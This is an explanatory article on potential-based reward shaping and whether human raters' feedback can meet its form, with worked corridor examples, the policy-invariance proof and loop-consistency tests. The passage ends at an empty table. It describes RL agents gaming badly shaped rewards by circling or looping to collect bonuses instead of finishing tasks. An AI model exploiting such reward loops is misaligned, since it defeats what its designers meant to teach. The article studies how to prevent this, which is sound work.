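# Can people give feedback that satisfies potential-based reward shaping?

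## What is being asked of a human rater

Potential-based reward shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The designer adds extra rewards to speed up learning, and gives them a particular mathematical form so that they cannot change which behaviour is best. The extra rewards usually come from a formula, but they can also come from a person who watches the program and presses a key for "good" or "bad". In that case, nothing ensures that the rewards have the required form. If they don't, the program can sometimes collect more reward by going round in circles than by finishing its job.

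### Agents, rewards and returns

The learning program is called the *agent*. At each step it is in some *state*, which is everything about its situation that affects what can happen next. For a robot in a building, the state might be just the room it is in. The agent takes an *action*, enters a new state and receives a *reward*, a number that can be positive, negative or zero. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state, and the agent learns by changing its policy to get more reward.

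In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, Knox and Stone distinguish tasks that come in *episodes*, which are unconnected stretches of activity that often end at a goal or a failure, from *continuing* tasks, which go on indefinitely. An agent that reaches the goal of an episode gives up any reward it could still have collected in that episode.

The agent's aim is to maximise its *return*, the sum of its rewards with later ones scaled down:

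return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

The *discount factor* γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At 0 the agent is myopic and counts only the next reward, while at 1 it counts a reward the same whenever it comes. At 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later counts for about 35 per cent as much. How far-sighted a given γ makes an agent also depends on how long a step lasts. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, mention an earlier system with a γ of 0.99 but steps of five milliseconds, so a reward one second ahead counted for only about 13 per cent as much as an immediate one.

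The *value* of a state is the return that the agent can expect from there on under a given policy. Where every action has a certain outcome, the values V under the best policy satisfy

V(state) = the largest, over the available actions, of [reward + γ × V(next state)].

An agent that knows these values doesn't need to search through whole futures. In each state, it weighs both the immediate reward for each step and the value of the state that step leads to. It can therefore pass up a small reward now for a larger one later. Praise for one step can also draw the agent away from a very different step, if it can get back to the praised one quickly.

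### From judgments to numbers

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, describe a teacher by a *feedback function*, which takes a state, an action and the state that follows, and returns a positive or negative number. This description fits a parent's stickers, a dog owner's scolding, and the two keys in Knox and Stone's experiments on discounting, one of which sent the agent +1 and the other −1. It assumes that the teacher gives the same number every time the same step occurs, which a real rater may not do.

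Nobody can rate every step of a program that takes millions of steps, so designers often fit a *reward model*, which predicts the rating a person would give to new behaviour, and use its predictions as reward. An early example is the TAMER framework, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009. According to the survey *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020), TAMER converts a person's feedback into rewards and fits a regression model to them.

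People can judge whole runs or clips rather than single steps. For *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated whole runs, and the researchers trained five reward models on each person's ratings. For *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected comparisons of 350 pairs of clips of a simulated robot driving to a goal. For each pair, a person chose the better clip and gave reasons, such as "safe clearance". The reward model gives every step a number, and training adjusts these numbers until the preferred clip tends to have the higher discounted total.

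Nayak and colleagues point out that comparisons of this kind determine only the order of the clips, not the reward for each step. They narrow the choice by favouring rewards that are small and change smoothly from step to step. But the agent collects these step rewards, so fitting the model can introduce a loop that the agent can repeat for more reward, even though no rater praised it.

### Help added to a task reward, or the only reward

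According to Knox and Stone, a person's rewards can specify the desired behaviour or, when a reward written in advance already specifies it, pass on knowledge about the task.

When feedback is meant to pass on knowledge, the designer keeps the *task reward*, which defines what the agent should achieve, and adds the feedback to it. According to *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019), the standard method is to convert the feedback into numbers, add them to the task reward and treat them like any other reward. One practical reason to keep the task reward, according to *CueLearner* (2025), is that the agent then needs less data from people.

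Nayak and colleagues add their feedback in this way, with a γ of 0.9. With the human feedback weighted at 0.2, their robot reached its goal without a collision in 77.5 per cent of test runs, compared with 67.5 per cent using the environment's reward alone. But they wanted the feedback to change the robot's behaviour, so that it took smoother paths and left more room around obstacles. Shaping in the strict sense is meant only to speed up learning, without changing the best policy.

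When human feedback has to specify the behaviour, it is the only reward. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes this as an alternative to coding a reward function by hand, in which a person observes the state and the action and gives the agent a number. It cites TAMER as an example. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) also classes TAMER as reward replacement, along with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models in which a model of people's preferences replaces a task reward.

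The question about form changes depending on whether the feedback is added to a task reward or replaces it. When there is a task reward, the policy that would be best without any feedback is a fixed standard. Adding potential-based feedback provably keeps that policy best, and Bahrpeyma stresses that the guarantee applies directly only when feedback is added to a task reward. When the feedback is the only reward, there is no original policy to preserve, so researchers have to measure success against what the person meant to teach. Knox and Stone do this with a separate score that is not used in training, such as the time the agent takes to reach the goal.

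Feedback that was entirely potential-based would be useless as the only reward, because under the usual conventions every policy would earn the same return from a given starting state. A rater who supplies the only reward must therefore use one stream of numbers to give both a reward for finishing and help that does not distort that reward.

### A corridor where circling pays

For example, a corridor contains room A, room B and a goal G, in that order. The agent starts in A, and the rater wants it to reach G. The ratings are the only reward.

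| Step | Rating |
|---|---|
| A to B | +1 |
| B to A | 0 |
| B to G (the episode ends) | +1 |

Each rating is reasonable on its own, since going forward and arriving are good and going back earns nothing. With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight from A to the goal receives 1 and then another 1 a step later, for a return of 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9.

An agent that walks between A and B for ever collects 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Call the return from this C. After two steps the agent is back in A with the same prospects as before, discounted twice, so

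C = 1 + γ × 0 + γ²C, which gives C = 1 / (1 − γ²) = 1 / 0.19 ≈ 5.26.

Circling is worth more than two and a half times as much as finishing. The agent chooses between them in room B. Going back to A gives no immediate reward but lets the agent earn C one step later, so it is worth γC ≈ 4.74. Entering G gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The agent will enter G only if the reward for that step is more than about 4.74. It faces the same choice every time it returns to B, so if turning back is worthwhile once, the agent will turn back every time.

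| γ | Return from A, straight to G | Return from A, circling for ever | What B to G must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 1.75 | 2.29 | 1.71 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.26 | 4.74 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 50.25 | 49.75 |
| 1 | 2 | unlimited | no finite number is enough |

With the ratings as given, the agent goes to the goal when γ is below about 0.62 and circles when γ is above it.

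A higher rating for reaching G would fix this, but the rater would have to know γ to choose it. A rating of 5 would be enough when γ is 0.9, but when γ is 0.99 it would have to be 50, which a person with one key for +1 and one for −1 cannot give. The same problem arises in other circuits. Knox and Stone consider any circuit that, like this one, gives an average reward of half a point per step, and put its return at about 50 when γ is 0.99. When γ is 1, a circuit with a net gain has an infinite return, which no finite reward for reaching the goal can match. Rewards written by language models can have a similar flaw, and *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer runs or a delayed ending.

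The ratings teach the wrong behaviour largely because the task ends at G. Suppose instead that the task continued, with the agent going from G back to A in one further step, rated 0, and carrying on. At a γ of 0.9, the full tour through G would then return about 7.01, against 5.26 for walking between A and B, so the same ratings would teach the right behaviour.

If the task is episodic again and entering G also earns a task reward of 10, the ratings are only a supplement. With a γ of 0.9, entering G from B is worth 11 and turning back is worth 4.74, so the agent finishes. With a γ of 0.99, turning back is worth 49.75, so the agent turns back, although without the ratings it would have gone straight to the goal. The designer can fix this by giving the ratings less weight. At a weight of 0.2, entering G is worth 10.2 and turning back 9.95, so the agent finishes. This fix doesn't work when the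 ratings are the only reward, because multiplying them by 0.2 scales both values equally and leaves the agent's choice unchanged.

### Exact form, or near enough

The trouble in the corridor comes from the 0. A rater who gave a point for the step from A to B and took nothing back for the return left a profit lying in the loop. Potential-based ratings leave no such profit. They require a *potential*, a function Φ (phi) that gives every state one number, such that for every step

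rating = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state),

with a separate payment for reaching the goal if the ratings are the only reward. Could a person's ratings have this form? As a matter of arithmetic they could, since anyone can read numbers off a formula. The harder matter is whether people can produce such numbers from their own judgment. When the agent steps from B to A, the rater would have to recall what the step from A to B earned and charge for it, even if the backward step looks harmless. Knox and Stone suspected that leaving no repeatable circuit with a net gain "may be severely unnatural for a trainer".

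Ratings can miss the exact potential-based form and still teach the task. In the corridor, with the other two ratings unchanged and a γ of 0.9, any rating below −0.71 for the step back sends the agent on to G. At a γ of 0.99, the rating has to be below about −0.97, and as γ approaches 1 the limit approaches −1, which is equal and opposite to the praise for going forward. The rater therefore has to penalize the step back more heavily when the agent gives more weight to future rewards.

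Ho and colleagues built a virtual dog-training game partly to test whether people's ratings come close enough to potential-based shaping. If they don't, the consequences depend on how far ahead the agent looks, whether finishing the task ends its rewards, and how its designer interpreted the ratings. A rater who pressed "good" may have meant only that the last step was right, without intending the point as a reward the agent could collect again.

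## Potential-based shaping and what it guarantees

The theorem about potentials grew out of failures that involved no human raters. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) tried to train an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it collected reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest. The corridor ratings, which give one point for moving from A to B and 0 for moving from B to A, have the same fault.

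*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) retells a second case, in which a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand beside it and vibrate. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced well-known "bugs" of this sort to rewards that are not differences of potential. They also proved that rewards that are differences of potential do not change the best policy.

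More training does not fix the problem. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, reduced the bicycle problem to a 20 × 20 grid with the start and goal in opposite corners. They gave the agent a fixed bonus for every move right or down. Over 50 runs of 100 episodes each, the agent got worse with training because it had found a loop that let it keep collecting the bonus.

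### How the extra rewards cancel

Ng and his co-authors write the potential-based reward for a step as

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the state that the agent leaves, a is its action and s′ is the state it enters. The action does not appear on the right, so two actions that lead from the same state to the same next state earn the same amount. Φ can be any function, sensible or not. But γ must be the discount factor that the learner itself uses, as *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020) points out.

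Klassen (2016) gives a small example without discounting in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper. Four states stand in a row with a goal after the last. Every step has a reward of −1, except the step into the goal, which has a reward of 100. If the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction, a step forward is worth +2 and a step back −1, so a trip there and back has a total reward of 1, and the agent can repeat it without limit. If the designer instead gives the four states potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step forward still gains 3, but a step back loses 3 and is worth −4. The trip there and back then totals −2, the same as with no added reward.

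The same cancellation works on longer routes. Over three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted total of the added rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Φ(s₁) and Φ(s₂) each occur twice, once with a plus and once with a minus, and with the same power of γ both times. Mathematicians call such a sum *telescoping*. Over n steps it comes to

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

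The agent has no influence on Φ(s₀), because it doesn't choose its starting state. If the run never ends, the other term approaches zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the run ends, the term is zero when the last state has a potential of zero. In both cases, the shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to the return of every run from s₀, however the agent behaves.

### Why the best policy stays best

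The proof that Klassen presents goes through *Q-values*. The Q-value of an action in a state is the return that the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible. The best policy takes the action with the highest Q-value in each state. Without shaping, and with R for the reward of the step, the Q-values satisfy

Q(s, a) = the expected value of [R + γ × max Q(s′, a′)],

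where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Then, on the right, add γΦ(s′) and take it away again inside the maximum:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = the expected value of [R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ × max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

The reward in the bracket is now R + F, the shaped reward, and the quantity Q − Φ stands on both sides in the place where Q stood before. So Q − Φ obeys the equation that defines the Q-values of the shaped task, and therefore

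Q in the shaped task = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

Potential-based shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every action in state s. Because Φ(s) depends on the state and not on the action, the best action stays the same.

The identity also holds for the Q-values of any fixed policy. Klassen concludes that a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal, which matters because real learners seldom reach the optimum. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) makes the broader claim that shaping preserves the whole ordering of policies, whether or not the potential is correct.

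### The corridor repaired

Suppose γ is 0.9 and room A in the corridor has a potential of 0. The rater wants to keep the +1 for going from A to B, so 0.9 × Φ(B) − 0 = 1, which makes Φ(B) about 1.11. The rating for going from B back to A must then be 0.9 × 0 − 1.11 = −1.11.

A penalty of 1, equal to the praise, is too small to cancel it, because the penalty comes one step later and the agent discounts it to 0.9. Each lap from A therefore earns a net reward of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and circling forever is worth about 0.53. That is too little to keep the agent from G in this corridor, but a penalty of 1.11 reduces the net reward of each lap to zero.

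Suppose now that entering G earns a task reward of 10, and that G has a potential of 0. The shaping for the step from B to G is then 0 − 1.11 = −1.11 as well. The agent in room B has these prospects:

| Choice in room B | Return without ratings | Return with the repaired ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Enter G | 10 | 8.89 |
| Go back to A, then walk to G | 8.1 | 6.99 |

Both returns fall by 1.11, the potential of B, so they still differ by 1.9. When γ is 0.99, the original ratings make the agent turn back despite the task reward of 10. If the ratings are recomputed for that γ, Φ(B) and the penalty for going back are both about 1.01, and the agent goes straight to the goal.

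### Loops under discounting

Without discounting, potential-based ratings are path-independent, meaning they add up to Φ(end) − Φ(start) regardless of the agent's route or how long it takes. A loop ends where it began, so its ratings add up to zero.

With discounting, the total also depends on the number of steps, n. It is γⁿΦ(end) − Φ(start), so two routes with the same start and end are guaranteed to have the same total only if they are the same length. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, call rewards *finitely conservative* if any two finite routes with the same start, end and length have the same total. They call rewards *conservative* if any two infinite routes from the same state have the same return. They prove that conservative rewards are exactly those that come from a bounded potential.

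The word *potential* comes from physics, where the energy needed to carry a weight up a hill against gravity depends on the heights of the bottom and top, not on the path. Jenner and colleagues treat Φ as the height of each state and the shaping reward as the slope, or *gradient*, of each step. Their only change to the usual definition of a gradient is to include γ. A set of ratings is potential-based if the states could be given heights that produce those ratings as slopes. The bicycle's reward is not potential-based, because a route that climbs on the way out cannot stay level on the way home.

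A loop of n steps under discounting adds up to

(γⁿ − 1) × Φ(start).

Because γⁿ is less than 1, this total has the opposite sign to the starting state's potential. It also depends on where the lap starts. In the repaired corridor, a lap totals 0 when counted from A and −1.11 + 0.9 = −0.21 when counted from B.

A loop can earn a positive total even when the ratings have the correct form. Let the potential be minus the number of steps left to the goal, so it is −2 in A, −1 in B and 0 in G. With γ at 0.9, the ratings are 1.1 for A to B, −0.8 for B to A and 1 for B to G. A lap from A to B and back earns 1.1 − 0.72 = 0.38. But the agent gains nothing overall, because any run from A collects a total of 2 in shaping. If the agent makes a lap first, the 2 it collects afterwards is delayed by two steps and counts for only 1.62, and the lap's 0.38 makes up the difference. Wiewiora (2003) writes in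 *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that no cycle yields a net benefit under such shaping. With discounting, this is true of the agent's whole return but not of the lap alone, so anyone who searches ratings for loops with a positive total has to allow for the discount.

### What must hold where an episode ends

The cancellation leaves the term γⁿΦ(sₙ), and in an episodic task the agent's choices determine the final state. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that this term can change which policy is optimal. In his example, the agent starts in a state with a potential of 0 and can move to one of two goals. The first has no reward and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent should choose the second, but shaping makes the first worth 1,000γ and the second worth 100 + 10γ,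 so the agent prefers the first when γ exceeds about 0.1.

Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the final step. He withdraws that proposal here because the same imbalance can arise between the states just before the two goals. Setting the potential to zero in whatever state a run stops does work, and this includes runs stopped by a time limit. In undiscounted tasks where every run reaches a goal, he finds that the goals can also share any one potential, since each run then gets the same extra reward. With discounting, the extra reward from a shared nonzero potential depends on when the agent reaches a goal, so zero is the safe value.

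Under this condition, the agent loses on the last step whatever potential it has gathered on the way. This can seem odd to a rater. In the repaired corridor, for example, shaping alone gives the agent −1.11 for reaching its goal. The condition also matters when a rater praises every step equally. With γ at 0.9, a rating of +1 for every step corresponds to a potential of −10 everywhere, which is harmless in a task that never ends. In an episodic task, the final step would need a rating of +10 to keep the ratings neutral, so a rater who gives it the usual +1 makes finishing 9 points less attractive.

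With potentials that reach zero at the goal, like the one based on the steps left, the rater doesn't have to give negative feedback for a success. But these potentials can also reward a failure more than progress towards the goal, as Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) found in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*. Their agent had to cross a small grid with a line of lava, and stepping into the lava ended the episode without reward. Since lava is an end state, its potential has to be zero, the same as the goal's. Halfway to the goal, with a potential based on straight-line distance, the step into lava earned about +0.5 in shaping, while the best step towards the goal earned about +0.12.

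Over a whole episode, runs that end in lava and runs that end at the goal earn the same total shaping reward. Only the goal adds a task reward, so lava is never the best choice. But early in training, the agent has not yet learned this. In the first 500,000 steps, 53 per cent of episodes ended in lava with this potential, compared with 23 per cent without shaping.

### Ratings that are nothing but shaping

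If the earlier ratings based on the steps left to the goal are the only reward, the agent has no reason to prefer any behaviour to any other. The ratings are 1.1 for A to B, −0.8 for B to A and 1 for B to G, which a careful teacher might give to reward progress and arrival and to penalize retreat. An agent that walks from A straight to the goal earns 1.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 2. An agent that walks between A and B forever earns 1.1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.38 per lap, which adds up to 0.38 / (1 − 0.81) = 2. From B, entering G and going back to A are both worth 1.

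The theorem itself implies this. If the task reward is zero everywhere, all policies are equally good, and shaping preserves the tie.

A rater could teach the task by giving the goal a very high potential, but the ratings would then break the condition on end states. With Φ(G) at 10 instead of 0, the step from B to G earns 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10. Walking straight to the goal then returns 10.1, while circling still returns 2. The agent learns the task only because of the violation, which adds 9 to the last step and so acts as a reward for reaching the goal.

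The sensible demand on a person whose ratings are the only reward is therefore

rating = task reward + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state),

with a potential of zero at the end. The rater in the corridor can meet it by changing one number. Ratings of +1 for A to B, −1.11 for B to A and +1 for B to G fit potentials of 0 in A, 1.11 in B and 0 in G, together with a task reward of 2.11 for reaching the goal. The rating for arrival can stay positive because it combines that reward with a shaping charge of 1.11.

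As it stands, though, this demand is too easy to satisfy. If Φ is zero everywhere and the ratings themselves are taken as the task reward, any ratings pass, including those that sent the bicycle round in circles. Jenner and colleagues show that on a finite set of states every reward function splits into a potential difference and a remainder, and that the remainder is unique once each state and step has been given a weight. The remainder has the smallest weighted sum of squares of all the rewards that differ from the original only by shaping, but it may not be what the rater wanted the agent to do. To find out whether a person's ratings distort a task, one has to define the task independently of the ratings, for instance by saying that only arrival at G counts.

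### The converse, and what it concedes

Ng and his co-authors also proved that, apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, potential-based shaping is the only change to the reward that is safe in general. *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping* (2021) states the result for added rewards: if F is not potential-based, then for some transitions and task reward, no policy that is optimal with F is optimal without it.

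"There exist" does not imply that a given set of flawed ratings will do harm in the task for which a person gave them. With γ at 0.9, the original ratings in the corridor did no harm when the task reward for reaching G was 10. If that reward is only 3, the same ratings make the agent circle, because entering G is then worth 4 and turning back is worth 4.74.

Harutyunyan and colleagues also trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, with a bonus for pushing the cart towards the side on which the pole leaned. The aim of this task is to keep going for as long as possible, so looping can suit it. The agent therefore did not fail as badly as it had on the grid, even though the bonus was not potential-based. The bonus still distorted the task, because a policy that holds the pole perfectly upright, so that it never leans, earns no bonus despite being optimal in the original task.

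Harutyunyan and colleagues add in a footnote that the converse assumes no knowledge of how the environment works. A designer with such knowledge has more freedom. Grześ notes that if the transition probabilities are known, it is enough for the added reward to have the same expected value for every action in every state. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, characterise all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a particular task.

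The 1999 proof allows for environments in which the agent could jump from any state to any other. A designer who knows that the agent moves on a grid can rule those out, but Jenner and colleagues show that this is not enough to make other forms of shaping safe. Suppose the designer knows which steps are possible but not, for example, where the walls are or how often a move fails. Potential differences are still the only additions that preserve the best policy in every environment that fits the designer's knowledge, provided that wherever two next states are possible, different actions might lead to them.

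The converse is therefore a weak objection when a person watches one agent at one task, because that person can check whether the loops in the ratings give more reward than finishing does. It is a stronger objection when a reward model learns from the ratings and a designer then uses the model in other buildings or alongside other task rewards, where a previously harmless loop may give the agent more reward than anything else it could do.

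### A potential as a first guess

Wiewiora found a second way to understand the theorem. Many learning programs keep a table with an estimate of the Q-value of every action in every state. After each step they correct the entry for the action they took, by a fraction of the error

reward + γ × (highest estimate in the next state) − (current estimate).

If one such learner receives potential-based shaping, and another receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to every table entry for state s, the same experiences change both tables by the same amount at every step. The second learner's higher starting values add γΦ(s′) to its estimate for the next state and Φ(s) to its current estimate. This adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to its error, which is the shaping reward that the first learner receives.

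The two learners also act alike if they choose actions by the differences between the estimates in a state, not by their absolute size. The common rules do this, including taking the action with the highest estimate, either always or with an occasional random choice instead.

On this view, potential-based ratings give the agent starting estimates of what to expect from each state, which it can correct through experience. A mistaken potential slows learning. Wiewiora warns that when the starting estimates are too low, the number of steps a learner needs to reach the goal even once may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Optimistic estimates avoid this in deterministic environments.

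The most useful potential is the true value of each state under the best policy. The shaped values are then zero everywhere, as Klassen notes, and the agent can choose well by looking only at the next reward. In their experiments, Ng and his co-authors approximated these values on a grid where a move succeeded with probability 0.8. They used minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, because an agent needs about that many attempts on average to reach it. They report that such potentials can shorten learning substantially. A rater would therefore have to estimate how promising each situation is, on a scale that stays the same from one step to the next.

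### Best policy and learned policy

The theorem concerns which policy is best, but a learner may fail to find that policy. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested both points on two 9 × 9 grids, one with a wall to get past and one with the lava. They used PPO, a widely used algorithm that trains a neural network, and let the agent see only nearby squares. The task reward was at most 1.

In one condition they rewarded the agent for every reduction in its straight-line distance to the goal and gave no penalty for an increase, as with the bicycle. Agents learned neither task in any of 20 runs, and the trained agents went round in loops in almost every test episode. They calculated that stepping back and forth between two neighbouring squares could yield a reward of up to about 2, twice the maximum for reaching the goal. When they used the same distances as a potential, the only change was that moving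 away was now penalised, and agents ended with average success rates of 97 per cent on the grid with the wall and 61 per cent on the grid with the lava.

On the lava grid, agents succeeded 61 per cent of the time with a potential based on straight-line distance, and 76 per cent of the time without shaping. Straight-line distance ignores obstacles, so it can lead an agent to a point where lava blocks its way. A potential based on the shortest open path raised success to 93 per cent.

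On the grid with the wall, when the agent had a narrower field of view, 3 of 10 runs with this better shortest-path potential never learned to reach the goal, although all 10 runs without shaping did. The agents that failed went in loops until time ran out. A likely cause was the small reward that negative potentials give an agent for standing still, which is 1 per cent of the remaining distance per step when γ is 0.99. These rewards raised the undiscounted return of an episode that ran out of time to between 2.5 and 2.8, compared with 2.1 for one that reached the goal.

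Khabibullaev and Dandekar then raised all the potentials except those of end states, so that the agent received a small penalty for standing still. Two of 10 runs still failed, for unknown reasons. Ten runs per condition on one small grid are not enough to estimate how common such failures are. But an agent can end up circling even when the ratings have the correct form, so circling alone doesn't prove that a rater has broken the rule.

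## How to test a set of ratings for cycles

We can check directly whether a rater has broken the rule by labeling each move on a map of the states with its rating, then calculating whether any potential could have produced those ratings.

### Loops that must add up to zero

*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) describes a version of this problem in a market where people swap goods directly. If every good has a price and exchange rates are ratios of those prices, nobody can profit by swapping wheat for wool, wool for salt and salt for wheat again. Conversely, if no round trip of swaps gains or loses anything, a consistent set of prices exists. Taking logarithms turns the ratios into differences, so the logarithms of the prices act as potentials.

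The same rule holds for ratings without discounting. On a connected map, the ratings are potential differences exactly when they add up to zero around every loop. If they are potential differences, they cancel around any loop. Conversely, if every loop adds up to zero, we can construct the potential by giving one state a potential of 0 and setting every other state's potential to the sum of the ratings along a route from the first state. This sum doesn't depend on the route, because if two routes to the same state had different sums, going out by one and back along the other would make a loop with a nonzero total.

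The test includes some loops that the agent cannot walk. The tester can follow a one-way move backwards by reversing the sign of its rating. For example, the agent can't leave the goal, so it can't walk a loop through it, but any two routes from the same state to the goal must still have the same total rating. Comparing such routes also exposes one-time bonuses. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* points out that a one-time bonus for a milestone cannot accumulate but can still change which path the agent prefers.

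Even a small map has many loops, but most of them repeat what others have already tested. Suppose there are V states and E rated moves. Choose V − 1 moves that link all the states without closing a loop. Their ratings fix every potential once one state has been set to 0. Each of the other moves closes one loop, and the potentials already predict what its rating should be. That leaves

E − V + 1 independent conditions.

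In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked people to train virtual dogs on a 3 × 3 grid of tiles. The dog was supposed to walk from the bottom left corner up the side and along the top to a house in the top right corner, staying out of a garden that covered the other four tiles. There are 24 moves between neighbouring tiles, or 22 without the two that lead out of the house. The researchers do not count the conditions, but the formula gives 22 − 9 + 1 = 14. Ten of them require the ratings for a trip to a neighbouring tile and back to total zero. The other four require the ratings for a trip around each 2 × 2 square of tiles to total zero.

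So if the ratings must be potential differences, a rater can freely choose only 8 of the 22 numbers. Nobody is likely to satisfy 14 equations by intuition, so almost everyone would fail a pass-fail test. A test is more useful if it measures how large the errors are and shows which loops they occur in.

Missing ratings make the test easier to pass. Eight ratings that connect all nine tiles always pass, because they form no loop. Testing only the shortest loops can also miss inconsistencies in longer ones. Jiang and colleagues draw a network of comparisons in which every triangle adds up to zero but a loop of six steps does not. The dog's map has no triangles to check, because every loop on a square grid has an even number of steps.

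### The test with discounting

When γ is below 1, the total for a loop need not be zero. Correct ratings give a loop of n steps from state s a discounted total of (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s), so the tester can work back to the potential:

Φ(s) = −(loop total) / (1 − γⁿ).

The loop total divided by 1 − γⁿ is the return from repeating the loop forever. If the ratings are correct, every endless route from s has the same return, −Φ(s), so any two loops through s must give the same value for Φ(s).

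Suppose γ is 0.9 and room A has doors to rooms B and C. The rater gives +1 for going to B and −1.11 for coming back. The discounted total is about 0, so Φ(A) must be about 0. The rater also gives +1 for going to C but −1 for coming back. That discounted total is 0.1, so Φ(A) must be −0.1 / 0.19, or about −0.53. No potential function fits both trips, and the agent gets more reward by walking to C and back than by walking to B and back.

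A loop on its own always passes this test, because some potential fits any ratings on it. If the agent can't leave the loop, it has no choices to make, so the ratings can't distort them.

On a map where the agent can undo every move, trips to a neighbour and back are the only loops that need checking. Suppose all such trips from a state s have the same total, c(s). For two neighbours s and u,

rating(s to u) + γ × rating(u to s) = c(s),

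rating(u to s) + γ × rating(s to u) = c(u).

Solving these for the rating of the move from s to u gives

rating(s to u) = [c(s) − γc(u)] / (1 − γ²),

which has the potential-based form, with Φ equal to −c / (1 − γ²). Jenner and colleagues prove a more general version by comparing pairs of two-step routes with the same start and end.

The shortcut magnifies small errors when γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.99 the divisor is only 0.0199, so an error of 0.05 in the total for one trip changes the implied potential by about 2.5. At γ = 1 the divisor is zero, so the shortcut fails, and longer loops such as the squares on the dog's map need a separate check.

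### Taking out the task reward

A rating for reaching the goal often combines shaping with the reward for finishing the task. If the ratings include a known task reward, as with the 2.11 for arrival in the repaired corridor, the tester should subtract it before checking for cycles.

The test should also include any penalty the learner incurs for taking a step. Ho and colleagues mention, for example, that a dog may dislike taking unnecessary steps. If every step carries a penalty, a loop with a small gain in the ratings may still be a loss overall.

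Sometimes the tester knows that only arrival earns a task reward, but not how much. With discounting, the loops away from the goal fix the potentials there, and the goal's own potential is 0, so

arrival reward = rating for the last step + potential of the state before it.

In the repaired corridor this gives 1 + 1.11 = 2.11, as it should. In the original corridor, with ratings of +1, 0 and +1 and a γ of 0.9, walking back and forth forever from B is worth 4.74. The potential of B is therefore −4.74, and the arrival reward is 1 − 4.74 = −3.74. Although none of these ratings is negative, together they are equivalent to potential-based shaping plus a penalty of 3.74 for reaching the goal.

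On the dog's map, estimating the arrival reward uses up one of the 14 conditions and leaves 13. Without discounting, the ratings don't determine the arrival reward, because they also fit a different arrival reward if you add the same constant to every potential except the goal's.

If the task might reward any move, any set of ratings passes the test. A net gain around a loop may be a rater's mistake, or the task may reward repeating the loop, as it would for a patrol robot.

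You can still compare one person's ratings with another's, or with a guess at the task reward. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes a measure called EPIC, which converts each reward function into a standard form without shaping and then measures how closely the two results correlate. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) define a family of distances that are zero exactly when two reward functions put all policies in the same order. They generated 49,152 pairs of reward functions for small random tasks and compared each distance with the loss from optimising the wrong member of the pair. One of their distances had a correlation of 0.856 with the loss, against 0.778 for EPIC. Close agreement between two raters does not rule out cycles, though, because both may have praised the same loop.

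### Splitting ratings into a potential and a remainder

One can measure how far ratings are from the required form by finding the potential that fits them best. Each candidate potential predicts a rating for every move, and the *least-squares* fit is the one that minimizes the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings. The remainder is the actual ratings minus the ratings predicted by this fit.

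Jiang and colleagues developed this method, now usually called HodgeRank, to rank things such as films from incomplete comparisons. For example, suppose there is no discounting and three states have ratings of +1 for A to B, +1 for B to C and −1 for C to A. The ratings around the loop add up to 1 rather than 0, so no potential fits them exactly. The best-fitting potential is −2/3 in A, 0 in B and 2/3 in C.

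| Step | Rating | Fitted rating | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
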